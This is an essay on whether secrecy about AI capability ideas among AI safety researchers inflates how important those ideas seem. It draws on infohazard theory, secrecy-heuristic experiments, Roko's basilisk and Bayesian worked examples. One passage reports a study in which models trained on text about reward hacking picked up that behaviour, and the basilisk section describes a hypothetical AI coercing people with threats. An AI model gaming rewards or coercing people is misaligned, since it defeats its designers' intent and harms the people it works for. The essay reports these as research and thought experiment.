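# Secrecy and inflated importance in research communities

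## What the claim is and why researchers keep ideas secret

Some researchers keep ideas secret because they fear how other people would use them. Weapons physicists and biologists have long done this. More recently, the practice has spread among people who study AI safety, or how to stop powerful AI systems from causing serious harm. Critics, several of them from that field, say that secrecy makes a group overrate its own ideas and that those who practice it tend to miss this effect.

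A hypothetical safety researcher, while studying how a language model stores facts, notices a change to the training procedure that might let a model learn as much from a tenth of the data. If the change works, companies could use it to build stronger systems sooner, perhaps before anyone knows how to make them safe, so she tells nobody. She doesn't run the experiment, because that would be work on making AI more powerful, and she searches the literature only briefly, because she doesn't intend to use the idea. A year later she thinks of it as a momentous discovery that she has had to keep secret. She may be right, or a doctoral student may have tried the same change years ago, seen it fail on large models and never written it up. She can't tell which, because she has neither tested the idea nor discussed it with anyone. Beren Millidge (2023), in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable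 Failure Modes*, reports meeting people like her many times.

An idea like hers, for making AI more powerful rather than safer, is called a capability idea. Critics say that keeping such ideas secret has three effects. The idea seems more important to its owner than it would in a published paper. The group becomes insular, learning from its own members and answering to few others. And criticism weakens, because people who never see an idea can't say what is wrong with it.

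Any of these effects can occur without the others, so evidence for one isn't evidence for the rest. A soft-drink company hides its recipe from outside chemists, yet it can judge the recipe fairly accurately from sales. A school of philosophers may publish everything it writes but read only work by its own members.

Secrecy and inflated importance can also reinforce each other. Suppose the researcher does tell two friends. Because the idea seems momentous, she chooses them more for their discretion than for their knowledge of training methods. They are impressed, partly because she has confided in them, and they have no data to challenge the idea, so they miss a flaw that a stranger would have spotted. The idea still seems important, which gives the three of them a reason not to tell anyone else. Because they can discuss it only with one another, they talk less to other machine-learning researchers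 and fall behind on what those researchers have already tried, so their next idea will seem newer to them than it is.

Much of the criticism that secretive researchers lose is informal. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish describe a case from the early 1970s in a post on risks from biology. A graduate student mentioned to other students that her laboratory might use a virus to put bacterial DNA into mammalian cells. A scientist named Pollack then reminded her supervisor that the virus causes tumours in small animals and makes human cells in culture look like tumour cells. The laboratory had not fully thought through the danger until then, and a rule of silence would have kept the student from mentioning the plan.

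These debates offer less evidence about insularity. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* argues that withholding research makes AI safety researchers less effective and isolates them further from the wider field. One of its examples is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) 2018 decision to keep most results internal by default. The argument is based on incentives and includes no measurements. Critics have made similar complaints about Leverage Research, a research group whose contested years were 2011 to 2019.

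Belief in an idea's importance can also lead to secrecy, since people who already think their ideas could decide the fate of the world have the most reason to hide them. A group of such people would look both secretive and self-important even if secrecy did nothing to inflate their opinion of their ideas. The existence of such a group therefore doesn't by itself support the critics. Supporting their claim requires comparing how people judge the same idea under different levels of secrecy, or identifying a step at which secrecy made the idea seem more important.

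### Information hazards and the case for silence

The debate takes its vocabulary from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. Bostrom's term refers to the risk, but people now call the information itself an "infohazard". Bostrom calls a bomb blueprint or the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen a data hazard, but a general idea can also be dangerous. For example, the idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all that a well-prepared developer needs. Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, which arises when someone draws attention to a potent idea that is already public. This shortens the search for an adversary, who has a vast number of possible ways to do harm to consider.

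This definition covers only true information. A training trick that fails is therefore not an information hazard, however alarming it sounds, and an untested trick is only a candidate. Anyone who calls an untested trick an infohazard is assuming that it works. Bostrom catalogued these hazards but declined to say how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of information.

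Publishing some ideas is clearly dangerous. Liu and Writer, in the script for an educational video, recall that in the 1990s someone anonymously published a simpler way to make fentanyl. Illegal laboratories used it to produce far more of the drug, which contributed to the overdose crisis. Liu and Writer distinguish knowledge that lets people harm others from knowledge that hurts the person who has it, such as the ending of a novel. AI researchers worry about the first kind, which is sometimes called an "exfohazard".

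Tamsin Leake's *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (2024) argues for silence about as strongly as anyone has. Leake is co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal, a group that studies the theory of goal-directed agents. Leake describes a race between alignment, meaning building a superintelligent AI that is safe, and building any superintelligence at all. In Leake's view, alignment is harder, and far more people with far more money work on the other project. Researchers should therefore ask whether a result helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. Leake thinks the answer is almost never yes, because any safe design is a few changes away from an unsafe one, and a method that makes AI easier to understand or more helpful will benefit every developer who reads about it. Leake adds, more speculatively, that alignment researchers probably reason better on average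 and so already have more of the insights they need, which means that publication mostly helps the other side.

Leake answers objections to secrecy by arguing that an idea that is already public can do more harm if more people think about it, and that even small contributions to the wrong side matter. Leake believes that alignment would be harder but not impossible if nobody published, and prefers that to the present situation. Leake thinks alignment researchers should talk privately with people they trust, but concedes that no infrastructure for this exists and advises them to keep their ideas to themselves.

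The premise about numbers holds up well. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted about 600 full-time workers in technical AI safety and another 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. These figures are rough because they rely on estimates of each organisation's staff from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output. One commenter inferred from past revisions that the count could be 50 to 100% too low, but the premise would still hold if the count were doubled. Another commenter suggested that the capabilities workforce grows by 30 to 40% a year, compared with 21% for technical safety. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

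The implications of the imbalance are less clear, because it also limits the damage that safety researchers can do. Suppose capability researchers outnumber them ten to one and are equally able. If every safety researcher switched to working full-time on making AI more powerful, capability research would gain about a tenth. If silence halved the speed of safety research, the proportional loss would be much larger. Leake's conclusion therefore depends on safety findings helping capabilities far out of proportion to the number of people producing them. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. Safety researchers helped develop it, and it turned erratic text predictors into products that millions of people wanted. Researchers dispute whether capability researchers would soon have developed it anyway, and much of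 the case for silence depends on questions like this.

Some arguments for silence don't depend on head counts. One is that a researcher can still publish a withheld idea later, but can't undo publication. Another is that waiting may do little harm. A commenter on the post about timelines reasons that if an interesting idea is true, people building advanced AI will find it in the course of their work, and he can discuss it freely once they have. He decides case by case, finds the decisions stressful, and expects never to learn whether he got them right.

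Crawford and colleagues suggest that in biology, well-meaning researchers probably outnumber the people who want to do harm and are often better educated, so they will think of many more dangerous possibilities than attackers would alone. Leake has the opposite concern about AI, where the other side may have more people to use an idea. Both concerns are reasons for discretion. Crawford and colleagues add that information can become dangerous after its release. The smallpox genome went online when nobody could print an organism from its sequence, and DNA printing has since become cheap.

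*consider keeping your threat models private* discusses a newer worry that AI systems may learn from what people publish about how AI could go wrong. In the experiment behind this worry, Hu and colleagues trained models on text about reward hacking, the practice of scoring well on a task without doing what its designers wanted. The larger of their two datasets had about 112 million words. Most of the change in behaviour had appeared after roughly 40% of that, which is still far more than a small group of authors could write about any one threat. The post gives this as one of several reasons not to be too worried, and it warns that a fully private discussion would lose the pooled judgement of public forums.

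People also keep quiet for reasons unrelated to dangerous knowledge. A biosecurity researcher who replied to Crawford and colleagues said this is often, perhaps usually, the case in his field. Governments and other powerful parties have stakes in the field, and a clumsy public proposal can discredit a good idea or the people behind it. Keeping quiet for these reasons implies nothing about how powerful an idea is, unlike keeping quiet about an information hazard, which is the kind of secrecy the critics have in mind.

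Few of those critics want everything published. Millidge would withhold a technique that sped up training a hundredfold. *self censorship is probably bad for epistemology* attacks the taboo on capability ideas at LessWrong, an online forum where much AI safety discussion takes place, but its author still would not publish a design for strong general AI. They disagree with Leake about which ideas to keep secret. Leake also sees benefits in publishing. An earlier post, *publishing alignment research and exfohazards*, lists feedback and clearer thinking among them, then describes sending the riskier posts as private links to a "very small intersection" of people. Those readers had to be trustworthy and people Leake could message without awkwardness, criteria that have little to do with who would be best at finding a mistake.

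### Holders, onlookers and the excess

Two audiences can overrate a secret idea, and they have different evidence. Holders know the idea. Onlookers know only that it exists.

Secrecy can give onlookers very good evidence that an idea is important. In 1945 the American government published the Smyth report, a general account of how its scientists had built the atomic bomb. According to Liu and Writer, the second public edition lacked a few sentences from the first about fission products that slow down further fission. This effect had nearly stopped the reactors at Hanford from working. Soviet researchers noticed the omission and correctly concluded that the effect mattered. Bostrom makes the general point that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable.

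So a high opinion of a secret idea is not in itself a mistake. People hide important things more often than trivial ones, and an onlooker should take that into account. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, gives the amount. Write *I* for "the idea is important" and *S* for "its owners keep it secret". Then

$$\frac{P(I\mid S)}{P(\neg I\mid S)}=\frac{P(I)}{P(\neg I)}\times\frac{P(S\mid I)}{P(S\mid \neg I)}$$

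Suppose, with invented numbers, that one idea in a hundred is important, and that people hide half of the important ideas and 5% of the rest. Important ideas are then ten times as likely to be hidden, and an onlooker who hears that an idea is secret should raise her estimate that it is important from 1% to about 9%. If she raises it to 50%, the extra 41 points are inflated importance, which is the part of an idea's perceived importance that comes from its being secret and exceeds what the secrecy warrants as evidence. The critics' claim, properly stated, concerns only this excess, because the secrecy does warrant the first eight points.

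If a community follows Leake's advice and hides nearly everything, its secrecy is almost no evidence that an idea is important, because it hides the unimportant ideas as well. Suppose it withholds every important idea and 90% of the others. The fraction drops from ten to about 1.1, and the same onlooker's estimate should rise only from 1% to 1.1%. An onlooker whose intuitions come from atomic secrets, where governments had some reason to choose what they hid, will still treat secrecy as strong evidence.

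A researcher who decides to keep her own idea secret gets no evidence from that decision that the idea is important. The researcher with the training trick hid it because she guessed that it was important, so if a year of guarding it has raised her opinion of it, she has counted the guess twice. For someone who receives a secret from a colleague or a manager, the restriction is evidence of another person's judgement, whatever that judgement is worth. In a secretive organisation, most people keep their own project secret and also see that other projects are kept secret from them.

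## Why people rate secret information more highly

In *The Sociology of Secrecy and of Secret Societies* (1906), the German sociologist Georg Simmel observed that people tend to keep others away from things of high value, and so suppose that whatever others withhold from them must be valuable. He thought that great achievements encourage the same habit, because most people can't see how anyone managed them and so come to associate importance with mystery. He called the resulting belief that "everything secret is something essential and significant" fallacious but typical.

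The inference is logically invalid, because even if every important thing were secret, plenty of secret things could still be trivial. But secrecy is some evidence of importance, so the critics' claim depends on whether people give secrecy too much weight.

Simmel wrote that outsiders imagine what they can't see of a secret, and give it more attention than they would if its owner published it. He said the holder enjoys a possession more because others have to do without it. His example was the child who boasts "I know something that you don't know", which he said happens even when the child has no secret.

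Bergman (2026), in *This article explains the secrecy paradox, but don't tell anyone!*, studied a Swedish internet forum thread about where the government built a secret command bunker during the Cold War. The thread began in July 2008 and was still active sixteen and a half years later. One user wrote that they knew the answer, as did a number of others, and that none of them would ever dream of posting it. Bergman deliberately didn't check whether such claims were true, because the study was about the status people gain by hinting at hidden knowledge.

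### Scarce goods and scarce information

In 1968, the American psychologist Timothy Brock proposed commodity theory, which holds that people value a thing more the harder it is to get, provided that someone can own it, pass it on and use it. Brock counted messages as commodities, so if he was right, people should find information more valuable and more persuasive when they believe that few others have it.

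In a well-known experiment by Amram Knishinsky, which the psychologist Robert Cialdini recounts in his book *Influence*, a company's salespeople telephoned buyers for food retailers to sell them beef. Some buyers heard only the usual sales pitch. Others also heard that imported beef would soon run short, and they ordered more than twice as much. A third group heard in addition that news of the shortage came from exclusive sources, and they ordered six times as much as the first group.

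These buyers may have been acting reasonably. A buyer who hears about a shortage before her competitors can stock up at the old price, so exclusive news is worth more to her even if it is no more likely to be true. The same applies to stock tips. With a research idea, it is easy to confuse the advantage of being the only one who has it with the quality of the idea itself. A company can profit from a training method that its rivals lack, but this exclusivity doesn't make the method work any better.

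Most later tests of commodity theory used consumer goods. In 1991 Michael Lynn pooled the early experiments in a meta-analysis and found that scarcity tended to raise value, though the effect varied considerably between studies. *Scarcity tactics in marketing*, a later meta-analysis of 416 effect sizes, points out that Lynn had few studies with which to explain the variation. Its own results depended on, among other things, why the product was scarce. Ladeira (2023) also pooled studies of scarce products and found a stronger effect when high demand had made a product scarce than when the seller had restricted the supply.

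A secret idea is scarce because its owner restricts it, which is the weaker of those two cases. It also fits Brock's conditions poorly if the owner has resolved never to use it or pass it on. Shoppers who want a product more because it is scarce don't necessarily think it is better made. The research on scarcity therefore makes it plausible that people value an idea somewhat more when it is secret, but it provides little evidence about whether secrecy makes them think the idea is correct.

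### The secrecy heuristic experiments

Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) ran a more direct test in *The Secrecy Heuristic*. They gave people identical information about foreign policy and varied only whether they described it as secret. They expected the label to matter partly because secret information sometimes is better, especially in strategic matters. People also know from gossip that secrets tend to be interesting, and they see governments go to great trouble to keep and steal them. The researchers suspected that people turn this experience into a general rule that secret information is better, which they called the secrecy heuristic, and apply it where it doesn't hold.

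*How secrecy can distort data* (2013) describes an experiment with 97 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant played a State Department adviser and recommended whether the United States should support four foreign politicians running for office. The participants read one good thing and one bad thing about each politician, for example that he had handled a border dispute well but appeared to be a crook. Some learned that the bad item was classified and the good one public, and the others learned the reverse. On a scale from 1 to 5, average support was 2.53 when the bad item was secret and 3.01 when the good item was secret.

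That gap of 0.48 is about an eighth of the scale's range. It reflects two label changes, with one item becoming secret and the other public, so the effect of adding a single label is probably smaller.

In another experiment, 56 undergraduates read two real government papers from 1995 about whether the United States should stop Belarus from selling fighter jets to Peru. According to the Lowy Institute, the State Department's paper supported intervention and the National Security Council's opposed it. For each student, the researchers randomly chose one of the two papers to present as formerly classified. The students then rated the quality of the information on an 11-point scale. Richey (2013), in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, reports average ratings of 7.46 for the paper presented as formerly classified and 6.93 for the other, a statistically significant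 difference at the 5% level.

The effect looks larger for the National Security Council's paper taken alone. It averaged 8 when students thought it had been secret and 6.89 when they thought it had always been public. The figures for the State Department's paper are missing, but if the two groups of students were about the same size, it must have averaged about 6.9 as a secret document and about 7.0 as a public one. Nearly all of the benefit therefore went to the National Security Council's paper, perhaps because students found it easier to believe that the Council had secret sources. With only about 28 students in each group, the difference between the papers may also be chance. In *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, published in The New York Times, the researchers reported that most participants preferred whichever paper they believed had been classified, although the averages suggest that this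 preference was stronger for the National Security Council's paper.

The remaining experiment used a real 1978 memo by members of the National Security Council about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. Some participants were told that the memo had been secret and for the council's use only, and others that it had always been public. Participants who thought it had been secret found it more useful, important and accurate, and thought the council had acted more wisely in using it. Richey reports a correlation of 0.41 between people's ratings of the information and their ratings of the decision. For a research group, the higher ratings of the decision may matter more than those of the memo, because they suggest that secrecy can make people think better of those who hold a secret as well as of the secret itself.

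Few researchers have followed up these experiments, and their results don't agree. Tore Pedersen and P. T. Jansen studied both intelligence analysts and students in *Seduced by Secrecy* (2019). Van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues, in *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (2026), report that both groups gave secret information more weight, but not when the problem was relatively simple. In *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* (2023), by Mandel, Irwin and colleagues, participants judged how accurate a report was likely to be from ratings of its source and its credibility. Van Gerwen and colleagues report that secrecy had no effect in that study.

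Travers has said that people fall back on secrecy as a sign of quality because the quality of information is hard to judge, which would fit both results. If so, the label should matter most when people have little else to go on, and less when the problem is easy to judge directly or somebody has already rated the source. This is a guess from a handful of small studies. If it is right, secrecy is especially likely to inflate how highly people rate an untested idea about how future AI systems will behave, because nobody has a track record or a quick experiment to check it against.

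Intelligence analysts have noticed something like the secrecy heuristic in their own field. A 2023 paper from the National Intelligence University describes American intelligence agencies as strongly preferring classified information to open sources, sometimes at the expense of accuracy. But analysts in that working culture have other reasons to prefer classified material, including that collecting it is their job. None of the experiments on the secrecy heuristic asked scientists to judge a scientific idea.

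Other studies examine how people react when they see only part of what a government knows. Nyhan and student co-authors (2021) gave people official documents that contradicted a conspiracy theory. Complete documents consistently reduced belief in the theory, while versions with passages blacked out had a smaller effect or none, apparently because readers drew their own conclusions from the gaps. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) argues from two survey experiments that when unnamed officials reveal a little about a secret military operation, people infer that it is going well and support it more. So people read meaning into secrecy, but whether they infer a cover-up or competence depends on what they already suspect. One onlooker might think a group that hides its research is brilliant, while another might think it has nothing to show.

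### How much a secret label is worth

A commenter on Richey's post, who signed as Dick Heuer, asked for evidence that trusting secret information more than open information is a mistake, since a classified report might well be more accurate than a newspaper story about the same event. Another commenter, Kristan Wheaton, replied that the participants had read the same text under both labels, so the label alone had changed their minds. Both are right. The experiments show that the label affects people's judgment, but that isn't an error if the label carries real information.

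Bayes' rule gives a benchmark for telling the two apart. Suppose that people keep 60% of important ideas secret and 20% of unimportant ones. Learning that an idea is secret then triples the odds that it is important, so someone who gave it a 1% chance of being important should raise that to about 3%. A third commenter on Richey's post pointed out that favouring secret information works as long as secret information tends to be better, and that officials make this less true when they classify documents just to be safe. Secrecy also becomes a weaker sign of quality in a research community that hides nearly everything.

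The calculation also assumes that the onlooker knows nothing about the idea except that it is secret. Once she has read it, the label should usually count for much less. Write *C* for the content she has read. With *I* for importance and *S* for secrecy as before, the rule becomes

$$\frac{P(I\mid C,S)}{P(\neg I\mid C,S)}=\frac{P(I\mid C)}{P(\neg I\mid C)}\times\frac{P(S\mid I,C)}{P(S\mid \neg I,C)}$$

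The last fraction now compares important and unimportant ideas with the same content. If the owners decided on secrecy by reading the same pages, and understood them no better than she does, they would have hidden both kinds equally often. The fraction is then 1, so the label gives her no further evidence of the idea's importance.

A reader can overestimate an idea's importance if she treats secrecy as further evidence after reading the document. Suppose she reads the idea carefully and concludes that it is as likely to be important as not. If she then triples the odds because the document is secret, she ends up at 75%. The extra 25 percentage points come from counting the same evidence twice, since whatever alarmed the document's owners was already on the pages she read.

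A secrecy label may still be informative about the source. A reader responding to the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog post *Secret Information Is More Trusted* argued that officials may write more frankly in documents they expect to stay secret. A student reading about fighter jets might have reasoned the same way, or supposed that the secret paper drew on intercepted messages that its authors couldn't quote. Neither inference is silly, because in both cases the label is evidence of something that isn't on the page.

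The reply works for some research secrets and not others. If a colleague ran a dozen experiments and then restricted a two-page memo that doesn't mention them, the restriction is a clue that the colleague knows much more than the memo contains. If the colleague had the idea last week and restricted the memo on a hunch, the label doesn't point to any hidden knowledge. A reader who is allowed to ask whether anyone has tested the idea will learn far more from the answer than from the label.

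None of the experiments measured how much of the effect was unjustified. To do that, researchers would have to ask participants how often they think officials classify good and bad documents, calculate how much the secret label should change each person's rating, and compare that with the actual change. In the study with the two jet papers, the students had read the full texts, so the label should have told them fairly little, and a gain of half a point out of eleven may still have been too much. It may also have been about right for someone who believes that secret papers have better sources. The experiments support the critics' premise that people rate secret information more highly, although the effect was modest and the participants weren't experts, but they don't show that people are wrong to do so.

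### Living with a secret

These studies are about people who receive a document labeled secret. The researcher with an untested training trick is in a different position, because she chose to keep the trick secret herself and has done so for a year.

The most relevant research on people who keep secrets comes from Michael Slepian, a psychologist at Columbia University. *The Experience of Secrecy* (2017), which he wrote with Jinseok Chun and Malia Mason, reports ten studies covering more than 13,000 secrets. It found that people fairly rarely had to hide a secret from someone in conversation, which is how most people picture secrecy. Far more often, their minds wandered to the secret when they weren't hiding it from anyone. More frequent mind-wandering to a secret also predicted lower well-being, while more frequent concealment did not.

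Slepian, Halevy and Galinsky (2019) built on the same distinction between hiding a secret around other people and thinking about it when alone. Hiding a secret during a conversation takes effort, which can be tiring. They proposed that secrecy can also tire people even without a conversation, through isolation and conflicting motives.

Thinking often about a secret idea could well make it seem more important. People tend to treat what comes to mind easily as more common or significant, and someone who can't discuss or test an idea keeps thinking about it without getting new evidence. But Slepian's studies measured how often people thought about their secrets and how they felt, not whether they came to overrate them. People presumably also think more about secrets that matter more, so the causation could run the other way.

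An older experiment comes closer to testing whether secrecy causes the higher rating. In *The Allure of Secret Relationships* (1994), Daniel Wegner, Julie Lane and Sara Dimitri had strangers play cards in mixed-sex pairs and told some of them to keep their feet touching their partner's under the table. Players who did this in secret reported more attraction to their partner afterwards than players who did it openly. Secrecy seems to have made the partner more appealing, but attraction between strangers in a laboratory is weak evidence about how people judge a theory about neural networks.

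This whole field calls for some caution. In 2012 Slepian and other colleagues reported that people who recalled a big secret judged a hill to be steeper than people who recalled a small one, as though the secret were a physical weight. *The burden of secrecy?* (2015) reports two failed attempts to repeat the result with larger samples, and a meta-analysis that also counted against it. Slepian's group later argued that the effect depends on whether people are preoccupied with the secret they recall. The separate finding about wandering minds rests on simpler evidence, people's reports of their own thoughts.

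Nearly all of this work concerns personal secrets. Bergman's summary lists infidelity, hidden desires, lies, poor performance at work and money troubles among the common ones. People keep secrets like these to avoid shame or punishment, and might be relieved if they turned out not to matter. Some personal secrets are happy, such as a pregnancy or a planned marriage proposal, and these can be energizing. A scientist who believes she has made a momentous discovery probably has more in common with someone hiding an engagement ring than with someone hiding an affair, though the comparison is imperfect because she may also be frightened of her idea.

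Researchers have studied secrets kept for an employer much less than personal secrets. An employee usually has colleagues who know the same secret and can discuss it with her, which could make it seem less important. But her employer decided to make it secret, and she may take that decision as a sign that her work matters. Studies of people hiding affairs can't show which effect is stronger.

### Roko's basilisk

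The AI safety community has a famous example of a secret that attracted more attention than the idea behind it probably would have on its own. In July 2010 a user called Roko posted a thought experiment on the LessWrong forum, imagining a future superintelligent AI that wanted to have been built sooner. The AI might punish people who had known it could exist and had not helped to build it, because the prospect of punishment would have given them a reason to help. Someone who had never considered the possibility would be safe, since a threat can't motivate a person who has never thought of it. Reading the argument was therefore supposed to put the reader in danger, and people later named it "Roko's basilisk" after the legendary creature that kills with a look.

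The argument has serious problems. Once such an AI existed, punishing people would use up resources without changing the past. Roko relied on unusual theories of decision-making, in which agents can influence each other by predicting each other's choices. Even on those theories, the AI has no reason to threaten a person who refuses to give in to such threats.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and co-founded what is now MIRI, angrily rebuked Roko, deleted the post and banned discussion of it on the site for several years. Copies and summaries spread elsewhere. In 2014 *Slate* ran an article that called Roko's basilisk the most terrifying thought experiment of all time, and many people who have read nothing else from LessWrong have heard of it. In a common version of the story, Yudkowsky deleted the post because he believed the argument.

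Yudkowsky denied this in a long comment on Reddit in 2014. He wrote that he had never thought Roko's argument was correct. He had been shocked that Roko believed he had found an idea that would harm anyone who read it, and promptly posted it on the public internet. Yudkowsky had also worried that some unknown variant of the argument might be a real hazard. He thought that nobody stood to gain from reading such ideas, so the chance of this one being true didn't matter in deciding whether to leave it up.

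If that was his rule, the deletion was almost no evidence that the argument was sound, because he would have deleted it either way. Onlookers didn't know the rule. They saw a prominent expert on dangerous AI react with alarm and erase something, and many drew the conclusion Simmel would have expected. We can't know how famous the basilisk would have become without the deletion, since a story about a vengeful machine is appealing in itself. But the ban certainly prevented the people who best understood the decision theory from explaining on their own forum, for several years, why the argument fails.

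## Why ideas kept secret are not corrected

In his 2023 post on infohazard norms, Beren Millidge describes researchers who silence themselves much as LessWrong's ban silenced the critics of Roko's basilisk. When Millidge entered AI safety, he supported keeping potentially dangerous ideas secret, but he turned against the practice after watching how it worked.

Millidge first argues that secretive researchers never hear criticism of their ideas. Discussion is often not enough to test an idea, and somebody has to run an experiment, because many clever ideas in machine learning have failed in practice and many successful ones sounded foolish at first. Safety researchers often lack the skill or patience to build a proper test, he says, and their colleagues may look down on them for doing capability work.

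Like the researcher with the training trick, a person who keeps an idea secret doesn't search the literature for it. Someone who has had three ideas that seemed dangerous and checked none of them will conclude that dangerous ideas are easy to think of. Even a careful search can mislead her, because researchers can seldom publish failures, so an idea that others tried without success may look untried.

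Someone who says she has an idea too dangerous to share can also gain standing, because she is presenting herself as clever enough to have thought of it and responsible enough to hide it. Nobody can contradict her without seeing the idea. Millidge compares this to finance, where traders who think a share is overpriced can "short" it, or bet that its price will fall, which helps bring the price down. People who doubt a secret idea have no similar way to lower others' opinion of it.

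A researcher who keeps an idea secret faces no penalty if it is wrong. Millidge offers an analogy, which he admits is uncharitable, of a party where socialist intellectuals all say they have billion-dollar business ideas but are too principled to start the businesses. Some of them may be right, but the other guests have little reason to believe them. Because people are rewarded for making such claims and face no penalty for false ones, he expects them to make too many, some sincerely and some cynically.

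A researcher gains status from a secret only if others know she has one, but the lack of criticism would mislead her even if she told nobody. So a group could stop granting status for secrets entirely and still overrate its ideas.

Millidge's evidence is his own experience as an insider. He writes that people told him many times about ideas they considered extremely hazardous and likely to advance AI capabilities. When he later learned the details, he found that the ideas had been in the public literature for several years, and that few people used them because their results were very mixed. He doesn't say how many ideas he heard or how many turned out to be new. He could also judge only the ideas that people eventually revealed to him, which may have been weaker than the ones they kept secret.

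When a reader asked for examples, another commenter gave a secondhand one. People at Conjecture, a London AI safety company where Millidge had worked, had supposedly thought of chain-of-thought prompting shortly before papers about it appeared, and judged it too hazardous to share. The technique gets a language model to write out the steps of a problem before answering. *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* credits users of the message board 4chan with discovering it and researchers with formalising it in 2021 and 2022. If the story about Conjecture is true, it fits only half of Millidge's account, because the people who kept the secret overestimated how new the idea was but were right that it was powerful.

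### A thousand ideas and a second opinion

A hypothetical example shows how much a missing critic can matter. Of 1,000 ideas for improving AI, 10 are important. Each author judges her own idea, and together the authors flag 80% of the important ideas (8) and 10% of the rest (99), so only 8 of the 107 flagged ideas, or 7.5%, are important. The authors judge most ideas correctly, but unimportant ideas are so much more common that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real discoveries.

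Now a second reviewer looks at the 107 flagged ideas. This reviewer is exactly as accurate as the authors and makes unrelated mistakes. On average the reviewer flags 6.4 of the 8 important ideas and 9.9 of the 99 others, so about 39% of the ideas that pass both reviews are important. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the second verdict multiplies the odds by eight, just as the first did:

$$\frac{8}{99}\times\frac{0.8}{0.1}=\frac{64}{99}$$

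A reviewer with the same training and friends as the author helps much less than an independent one. If both learned from the same teacher to trust analogies with the brain, both will believe a bad idea built on such an analogy. In a simple model of this, the reviewer sees exactly what the author saw on some fraction of ideas and judges the rest independently. Taken alone, this reviewer is as accurate as an independent one.

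| How often the reviewer shares the author's view | Ideas flagged twice | Important ones among them | Share important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 16.3 | 6.4 | 39% |
| One time in five | 34.4 | 6.7 | 20% |
| Half the time | 61.7 | 7.2 | 12% |
| Always | 107 | 8 | 7.5% |

A reviewer who shares the author's view on only a fifth of ideas reaches half the share that a fully independent reviewer would. Agreement feels equally reassuring in every row, so an author whose close friend also thinks her idea is very important may feel that two people have checked it, when the effective number is closer to one.

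The example probably overstates how well people judge ideas. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed 25 specialists in language processing pairs of research ideas taken from papers and asked which idea in each pair had done better when both were tested. Five people judged each of 45 pairs, and the majority picked the better idea 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. Individuals agreed with their group's majority on 75.1% of judgements, compared with about 69% if all five had guessed at random. The specialists therefore seem to have shared a slight preference, but it didn't favour the better ideas, and more complicated mathematics often misled them.

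This test was hard because the researchers chose a challenging set of pairs, each judgement took about nine minutes, and the ideas came from papers, which had presumably filtered out most of the hopeless ones. Spotting a bad idea should be easier than choosing between two reasonable methods. Still, a reviewer who does no better than chance adds no evidence about which idea is better, however independent they are. For ideas like these, an experiment is much more informative than another opinion.

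### Reasons for silence and reasons for belief

An author may be right to keep an idea secret even if she knows it has only a 7.5% chance of being important. If publishing an important capability idea would do serious harm, secrecy is the better choice whenever that harm is more than about 13 times the loss from keeping quiet. People insure their houses against fire, which is much less likely, without coming to believe that their houses will burn down.

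Suppose that all 107 authors keep their ideas secret. If each gives her idea a 7.5% chance of being important, the group is well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often their ideas turn out to be important. If each is instead convinced that her idea is important, 99 of them are wrong. They keep the same secrets in both cases. In the mistake that Millidge describes, an author starts out thinking that the chance of harm is large enough to justify secrecy and ends up believing that her idea works.

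Millidge describes most of these ideas as "big, if true", and says that people go on to treat them as true. It is easy to slide this way because the precautions are the same whether the author thinks her idea is true or only possibly true. In both cases she avoids the topic at dinner, encrypts her notes and calls the idea an infohazard, and nothing in this routine reminds her of the 7.5%.

The belief then affects decisions that silence alone would not affect. An author who is convinced that she has found a major advance may trust her judgement more on the next idea, tell a funder that her group has insights it can't discuss, or conclude that superhuman AI must be only a few tricks away because she thinks she has already found three. An author who gives her idea a 7.5% chance of being a major advance has little reason to do any of this.

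Waiting quietly until capability researchers publish the same idea avoids the slide into inflated importance. One alignment researcher who replied to Millidge pointed out that this strategy is good even if the idea is wrong. Another comment on the debate expressed the same view of secrecy but conceded to Millidge that, with poor feedback, someone can keep making bad decisions about what to hide for a very long time without noticing.

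Other critics accept his worry about calibration but object to his standard of proof. He says nobody should call an idea hazardous without, among other things, evidence that it works on real systems at scale. The alignment researcher compared this to judging an early rocket by the standards of aeroplanes. The rocket wouldn't fly for years because nobody had invented its fuel, but work on the fuel would still be real progress. On this view, the most hazardous AI research may be obscure theoretical neuroscience that explains one piece of how the brain works but improves no existing system and can't yet be tested.

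That is a good reason to be silent about some untested ideas. It gives their owners no more reason to believe in them, and arguably less, since ideas that can't yet be tested haven't passed a test. The thousand-idea example also shows why a cautious person might refuse to let a second, independent reviewer decide what to publish. The reviewer clears about 91 of the 107 ideas, and on average 1.6 of those are important. Someone who thinks a single leak could be catastrophic may keep all 107 secret, but she can still use the reviewer's verdict to decide how highly to rate her own ideas.

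### Overclaiming in the open

Researchers who publish everything also overrate their work. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, surveyed people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Respondents read that about 21% of submissions had been accepted over the previous four years, then estimated the chance that their own paper would be accepted. The median estimate was 70%, and the conference accepted 25.8% of submissions. More than 5% of the estimates were 100%. Estimates up to 35% were fairly accurate, but above that level they had no correlation with acceptance.

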